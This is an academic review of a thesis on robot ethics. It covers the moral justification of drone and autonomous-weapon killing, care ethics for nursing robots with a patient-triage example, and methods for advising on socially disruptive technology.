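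The legal scholar Paul Kahn had made a very similar argument a decade earlier. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*, Kahn (2002) held that soldiers may injure each other only while each side puts the other at risk. A state naturally tries to protect its own troops, but if it succeeds completely, it loses the moral basis for killing the enemy's. Its use of force must then become a kind of policing, with different rules of engagement and different institutions to control it. Police officers may not shoot people just because they belong to a hostile group. They must pursue individuals for what they have done, and arrest them if they can. Kahn (2011) later asked the same question about drones, and compared their use with assassination.

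In *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, Kaempf applies this reasoning to American wars since 1991. He cites Iraq in 2003, where 139 American soldiers died between the invasion and President Bush's "Mission Accomplished" speech, only 31 of them in combat. He concludes that the United States can fully comply with the laws of war and still be unable to justify killing enemy soldiers, because it no longer shares their risk.

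Kaempf concedes that every army looks for an unfair advantage and that perfectly equal risk has probably never existed. He cares about a rough balance of risk over the war as a whole. This leaves the limit vague, as does Johansson's "high extent". If a side that loses one soldier for every hundred it kills may still claim self-defence, it is hard to say why a side that loses one for every thousand may not.

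Kahn requires that both sides face danger, whereas the reconstructed version of paper II requires only that the people doing the killing, or their comrades, face some. If a drone crew is out of the enemy's reach but is protecting infantry, the reconstruction allows the crew to fire because the infantry are in danger. For Kahn, whether the crew may fire also depends on how much danger the war as a whole poses to each side.

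### Strawser's duty to protect soldiers

Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, quotes the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who sees drones as the latest step, after weapons like the bow and the cannon, in a long history of moving warriors further from their enemies. In *Moral Predators* (2010), Strawser argued that armies can have a duty to use drones, because someone who orders a worthwhile task shouldn't expose the person doing it to a deadly risk that does nothing to help. Similarly, a bomb disposal officer who has a robot shouldn't have to work without it to be fair to the bomb-maker.

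Strawser's principle applies only when the war is just and the drone does the job as well as a soldier would. It doesn't permit a commander to shift the danger onto civilians, so it wouldn't settle the farmhouse case. But it is a serious problem for Kahn, since it seems perverse that a soldier should have to seek out danger to gain the right to defend the innocent.

Van der Linden, who opposes drone warfare, also rejects the argument from mutual risk. If an unjust campaign makes it wrong for a drone operator to kill a man, it would also be wrong for the operator to kill him in a gunfight. Mutual danger can't make an unjust killing just, though it can explain why the law treats soldiers on both sides alike.

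Step 1 of the reconstruction has a further weakness. The law lets soldiers kill sleeping enemies, who threaten nobody at that moment. People may also use force to defend others. If an army is about to overrun a town, the townspeople are in danger whether humans or robots defend them, and a robot that stops the attack saves lives even though it isn't alive itself.

The right to defend others narrows the conclusion of paper II but does not refute it. If a state cannot appeal to self-defence, it has to justify its robots' killing as defence of the people it protects, and that justification depends on whether its cause is just. A conscript in an invading army can at least plead that the defenders were shooting at him, but a government that invades with robots cannot make that plea for anyone.

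### Simpson and Müller's defence of some killer robots

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend some uses of autonomous weapons without relying on a simple count of lives. They ask whether robots distribute risk fairly, and approach the question by comparing public policies. In their example, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 of them will probably die. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11 by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, which seems unfair to them. Another policy removes the risk entirely for half the population and halves it for the rest. Nobody has much reason to object to this policy because, although it is unequal, it makes everyone safer.

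Simpson and Müller argue that using good enough robots would resemble the second policy. The attacking side's soldiers would face no risk, and civilians on the other side would face less risk than from a human army. The robots must be less dangerous to civilians than an all-human force and as safe for civilians as technology allows. Simpson and Müller think some robots could meet both conditions, especially under water, in air-to-air combat, or on a border where the targets are tanks with a distinctive shape and heat signature.

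This doesn't fully answer the question in paper II of whether enemy combatants have a complaint about being killed. Simpson and Müller assume they have none, and discuss only the risk to civilians. They say little about the mutual-risk argument itself, and refer readers to replies by Strawser and Uwe Steinhoff.

Their comparison also assumes that the war will happen with or without robots. If robots halved the danger to civilians in each war but made wars three times as likely, civilians' overall risk would rise by half. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that this "threshold objection" is serious and that their two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for the just use of robots. Their argument therefore does not refute Paper I's warning, which may be the more important of Johansson's two points.

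Apart from concerns about risk, some people object to killer robots because it seems degrading to be killed by a machine. Sparrow argues that such killing fails to respect the enemy's humanity, but admits that the strongest form of this argument depends on thinking of the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, it is harder to distinguish from a missile. Simpson and Müller expect the horror of being killed by robots to fade with familiarity, as the horror of artillery did.

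### The operators, and who may attack them

Johansson asked in the KTH article whether someone on the other side of the earth could permissibly attack the people who control the drones. Under the equality of combatants, military operators in an armed conflict are fairly clearly permissible targets, because they are soldiers taking part in hostilities and distance doesn't give them immunity. So drone war is not strictly riskless, since the enemy may strike back if it can.

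Van der Linden points out that drone operators at Creech Air Force Base, near Las Vegas, go home to civilian neighbourhoods after their shifts, much like the militants they watch. An attack on them could easily kill their neighbours. He suggests that moving the control stations away from towns, or closer to the fighting, would reduce this danger.

Johansson also questioned the practice of having an operator follow one person for days, perhaps a week, before killing them. She thought the resulting trauma could be as severe as an ordinary soldier's, and drone crews do seem to have mental health problems about as often as combat pilots. Van der Linden bases his main moral objection on the same practice. An operator who has watched a man eat with his family has come to know him as a person and not just as a threat, and van der Linden considers it inherently wrong to kill him then. Yet watching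 him for so long also lets the crew avoid killing his family, so a rule against it could make strikes more dangerous for civilians.

### The operator who leaves the loop

In Johansson's scenario, an operator has two drones and too little time, and "man becomes the weakest link" without anyone deciding to hand over control. She predicts that people will lose control through habit and workload, which can happen even where a human formally approves every strike.

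The 2026 war on Iran offers a partial test. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to support targeting, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, though many teams can work at once. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

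The reports are consistent with Johansson's prediction but don't confirm it. Old intelligence can also mislead people who don't use AI, and only the Pentagon's records could show how long anyone spent checking the target. But the pace makes the worry reasonable, and a rule that only requires a human to press the button wouldn't address it.

### Revising the law

In paper I, Johansson calls for changing the laws of war, either through a general revision or through extra rules just for drones. The abstracts don't specify the wording. Judging by her arguments, useful additions might state how much risk an army must accept to spare civilians, require governments to publish the results of their strikes, and restrict killing by robots when no human is under threat.

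Other writers draw different conclusions from similar worries. Van der Linden wants an international ban on all armed drones, including autonomous ones. Simpson and Müller oppose a ban and want governments to test and license autonomous weapons as they do medicines.

International talks have focused on autonomous weapons and have largely left out remotely piloted drones, the subject of paper I. The talks take place mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 its member states instructed a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly also voted, by 166 to 3, for separate consultations in New York, where no state has a veto.

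Under the convention, a new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states accept it, so a protocol agreed at the November conference could not take effect before May 2027. For now, autonomous weapons fall under the same general rules on distinction and proportionality that Johansson found too broad.

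## How should care robots behave, and how should a society prepare for disruptive technology?

In *Robots and the Ethics of Care*, paper III of the thesis, Johansson looks for a moral theory suited to robots in hospitals and nursing homes. Earlier writers on robot morality mostly considered utilitarianism and deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and usually had a generic advanced robot in mind. Johansson thinks the robot's job matters, because a robot that washes and feeds sick people raises different questions from one that fights. For care robots, she investigates the ethics of care.

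Care ethics began with feminist psychologists and philosophers around 1980. Carol Gilligan argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that psychologists had mistaken thinking in terms of rights and rules for moral maturity. Many of the women she interviewed asked instead who would get hurt and what they owed to the people close to them. Nel Noddings turned this way of thinking into a moral theory in *Caring* (1984). Care ethicists begin with the fact that everybody depends on others as a child and most people do again when ill or old. On their view, a good carer notices what a particular person needs, responds, and checks whether the response helped.

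### Programming a theory or letting the robot learn

In the top-down approach to robot morality, engineers write principles into the robot, which applies them to each case. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the best-known example. In the bottom-up approach, the robot learns from examples and correction, much as a child does. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) also discussed hybrids of the two in a report on military robots. Many of today's language models are hybrids, since they learn most of their moral vocabulary from human writing and their developers then train them on written principles.

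Johansson asks whether the ethics of care is a suitable theory to implement. Implementing a theory sounds top-down, which is an awkward fit because many care ethicists distrust general principles. A programmer can write "never leave a patient on the floor", but "respond to what this person needs" leaves nearly everything to interpretation. A robot that learned from nurses would avoid this problem, but it would also learn their bad habits. If overworked staff go first to whoever shouts loudest, the robot will learn to make quiet patients wait. The best approach is probably a hybrid that learns to recognise needs but also has a few fixed limits.

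### Natural care and ethical care

However the theory is built into the robot, somebody has to decide what "care" means in it. Johansson argues that the word should mean something slightly different from what it means in everyday speech, and distinguishes "natural care" from "ethical care". In everyday speech, caring about someone mostly means being fond of them or worried about them, and people who care in this sense may still act wrongly. A father who loves his son may lie to the police for him, and a nurse may give a favourite patient time that sicker ones need. Presumably the distinction is needed because a theory that tells people to act from care must use the word in a sense in which caring helps make an act right.

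Noddings had used almost the same pair of terms to distinguish two motives. A mother shows natural caring when she gets up for her crying baby because she wants to. When she is exhausted and doesn't want to, she shows ethical caring if she gets up because she remembers caring and being cared for, and wants to remain a caring person. Ethical caring therefore depends on memories of natural caring.

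A robot was never cared for as a baby, so on Noddings's account it seems incapable of care. Johansson distinguishes the everyday notion of care from care as a value that guides moral action, and a robot might follow such a value without ever having been loved. This distinction gives paper III a way to apply the theory to machines. A follower of Noddings could reply that little remains of the ethics of care without the memories of being cared for and the feelings.

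### Which patient should the robot help first?

Johansson mentions that future care robots might have to decide which patient to help first. To see what the theory recommends, suppose two patients call a robot late at night. Anna has dementia and is frightened. The robot has sat with her every night for a month, and its voice calms her. Bertil arrived that afternoon and has fallen beside his bed. He says he is fine, but he can't get up.

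A robot with something like natural care would go to Anna, because it knows her and her distress is obvious. On the reading above, a robot with ethical care would go to Bertil, because a patient who says he is fine after a fall may well have broken a hip. Unlike a simple ranking of emergencies, the theory also covers how the robot should treat Anna. It should tell her that it has heard her and when it will come, call a nurse if there is one, and come when it said it would.

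A utilitarian would compare waiting times. Suppose Bertil needs 10 minutes of help and Anna needs 20. If the robot goes to Bertil first, Anna waits 10 minutes, and if it goes to Anna first, Bertil waits 20. The robot should start with Anna only if each minute of her wait is more than twice as bad as each minute of his. This rule is clear, but because a long visit keeps everyone else waiting, it tends to push back patients who need a lot of time, often people with dementia. A care ethicist would say that Anna's need for slow help is no reason to put her last.

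The ethics of care has no formula of its own, however. If both patients had fallen and were in equal pain, it wouldn't settle whether the robot's month of nights with Anna should count in her favour. Noddings gave closeness great weight. She notoriously denied that she was obliged to care for starving children in Africa, because she could not complete a caring relation with them without abandoning people to whom she already had obligations. A hospital can't deny its obligation to a patient in the next ward on such grounds. Some care ethicists add a principle of justice for these cases, but then the robot has two theories and needs a way to settle conflicts between them. Johansson's conclusion that the ethics of care *may* be suitable seems about right.

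### Designers and human caregivers

Johansson credits Aimee van Wynsberghe as perhaps the first to connect the ethics of care to robot design. Van Wynsberghe wants the theory to guide engineers and sees little use in building it into the robot itself. She is concerned with present and near-future robots, whereas Johansson also considers more autonomous ones. In van Wynsberghe's method, designers first study the practice the robot will enter, who takes part in it, and how it expresses values such as attentiveness. For example, a nurse lifting a patient also looks him in the face and feels whether he is tense. A robot that lifts the patient by itself removes this contact, while an exoskeleton worn by the nurse preserves it and still protects her back.

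On this approach, the robot on the night ward would pass both calls to a nurse. That is a better answer for the machines now in use. Van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins later argued, in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), that nobody has given a good reason to build machines that reason morally. But if one nurse is looking after 40 residents, the order in which the robot reports the calls may decide who gets help first. If it does, the robot's designers will have made much the same choice that Johansson wanted a robot to be able to make well.

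In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), Shannon Vallor worried about how robots would affect the people who stop giving care, while other philosophers had mostly asked how robots would affect patients. The paper appeared in *Robotics*, the issue of Philosophy & Technology that also contained Johansson's drone essay. Vallor argued that looking after others teaches people empathy and reciprocity, and that someone who hands the work to a machine may never develop them. She accepted that caregivers need relief, since exhaustion also destroys empathy. Her worry applies more to the robots Johansson discusses than to van Wynsberghe's exoskeleton, because a robot that can judge what patients need leaves less for a human to do.

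Evidence from Japan, which has promoted care robots for years, is mixed. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes a nursing home's trials of several robots. Staff gave up on a lifting robot within days because wheeling it from room to room cut into their time with residents. A humanoid robot that led exercise sessions needed a caregiver beside it to repeat its instructions. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), a survey of many homes by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, is more encouraging. Homes that adopted robots employed more people and kept them longer, and staff shifted towards tasks that call for a human touch. These homes may have been better run to begin with, but the pattern suggests that the loss Vallor describes isn't inevitable. None of the robots in these studies came close to choosing between patients on moral grounds.

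### Why is it hard to give advice about disruptive technology?

A regional government considering robots for its nursing homes would like to know what the machines will be able to do in 20 years and what kind of society they will work in. In paper VI, Carlsen and colleagues argue that such advice is hard to give because of co-evolution. Technology and society change each other, so one can't forecast the technology first and then work out its effects on society. If young people stop training as nurses because they expect robots to take the jobs, the resulting shortage will push hospitals to buy robots, and manufacturers will start to design them for wards with hardly any staff. A forecast made today could easily miss all of these changes.

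The philosopher David Collingridge described a related dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't know its effects. By the time they know the effects, too much depends on it for change to be easy.

Technical novelty is also a poor guide to social effects. *What are socially disruptive technologies?* (Hopster, 2021) repeats two examples from paper VI. Airliners transformed society, even though they improved step by step, with no radical change in how industry built them. Anti-lock brakes and the self-supporting car body were radical changes for the car industry in the 1970s but made little difference to anyone else.

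The abstract of paper VI mentions four basic principles for giving advice in these conditions but does not list them, and the thesis abstract adds that they involve interdisciplinary and participatory elements. Judging by the method the paper recommends, the principles probably require advisers to treat technology and society as changing together, draw on several disciplines, involve people other than experts, and consider more than one possible future. Existing methods could fall short of this. A Delphi survey, for instance, in which experts revise their forecasts over several anonymous rounds, leaves out everyone else.

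### Multiple expertise interaction

Carlsen and colleagues outline a method called "multiple expertise interaction", which combines parts of earlier methods. A group of experts from different disciplines assesses how the technology might develop, while external scenarios describe relevant changes that might occur in the surrounding world. Participants then discuss the alternatives in "convergence seminars", which the paper adapts so that participants take several possible futures seriously.

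Two of the co-authors, Marion Godman and Sven Ove Hansson, had already run four convergence seminars on nanobiotechnology in Europe. Participants first split into groups, and each group imagined one future and looked back from it on an earlier decision. They then formed new groups that mixed people who had imagined different futures, and compared their conclusions. For the nursing homes, one group might imagine that the robots worked well and the region had closed its nursing school, and another that the manufacturer had gone bankrupt. A member of the first group would probably start to doubt the decision to close the school after talking to a member of the second.

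This seems a good way to find decisions that people won't bitterly regret, but it doesn't show how likely each future is, and the number of futures grows quickly. Three paths for the technology and three for the outside world make nine combinations. If each of those can branch in nine ways again after 10 years, there are 81, too many for a seminar to discuss. Somebody has to select a few, and that choice may shape the advice as much as the discussion does. The paper suggests further work on a "bottom-up" scenario method to capture co-evolution, which presumably means building scenarios from particular developments instead of starting with a few grand trends. This method is unrelated to the bottom-up learning of robots.

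### Paper VII and robots for civil protection

Paper VII applies these results to autonomous systems. It also draws on a workshop, but the thesis abstract doesn't describe the participants or findings. The paper is very probably an early version of *Co-evolutionary scenarios for creative prototyping of future robot systems for civil protection* (Carlsen, Johansson and colleagues, 2014), an article by four of paper VI's six authors. Civil protection means work such as rescuing people from fires and floods, so these robots are not meant for war or nursing.

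The phrase "creative prototyping" suggests that people invent robots to suit an imagined future and then ask what those robots would change. If floods had become common and the rescue services were short of staff, participants might sketch a swarm of small robots that search flooded houses. Some residents might then ignore evacuation orders because they expect a robot to fetch them, so the next generation of robots would have to carry people as well as find them. Working through this sequence would make the co-evolution of technology and society part of the scenario, which a list of the technology's expected effects cannot do.

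### What makes a technology socially disruptive?

Business writers took the term "disruptive technology" from Clayton Christensen, who used it in the 1990s for products that start out worse than their rivals, appeal to a fringe market, and end up displacing the established firms. His favourite example was the small floppy disk. Hopster points out that the disk disrupted an industry without changing any basic practice or concept, whereas the mechanical ventilator made people reconsider what it means to be dead.

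Hopster proposes seven criteria for social disruptiveness. A technology is more disruptive if its effects go deep, reach many areas of life, touch things people value, raise ethical problems, are hard to predict, arrive quickly and are hard to undo. A technology doesn't have to meet all seven to be disruptive. A technology can also be very important without disrupting society. Modern life depends on wastewater treatment, but Hopster calls it a "socially sustaining" technology because it keeps existing practices going.

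Hopster lists health care robots among the technologies likely to disrupt communities of many kinds. Their disruption is deep, since they raise the question of what counts as care, but judging by Wright's nursing home, they have been slow to arrive. They could also be both sustaining and disruptive. A robot that keeps an understaffed home open preserves the institution but changes what residents can expect from its staff.

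In *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) propose a newer definition with the narrower purpose of picking out technologies that need ethical analysis specifically because they disrupt society, such as deepfakes, cultured meat and birth control. They argue that such technologies make it harder for people to orient themselves morally and to coordinate with each other. 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Is Pornography a Socially Disruptive Technology?* (2026) illustrates the idea with the contraceptive pill. The pill helped make sex before marriage acceptable, but societies are often unsure how to regulate new behaviour until new norms replace old ones.

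In 2021 Hopster held that disruption could be good or bad depending on the context. Anderson and colleagues now count the disorientation itself as a harm, even where the eventual result is moral progress. They add that the resources for coping with it may be unequally distributed. Coninx and Löhr similarly argue in *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* (2026) that disruptive technologies force people to adapt and that those with fewer resources suffer more of the harm. With care robots, families with money could keep paying for human caregivers, while everyone else would have to rely on robots in old age.
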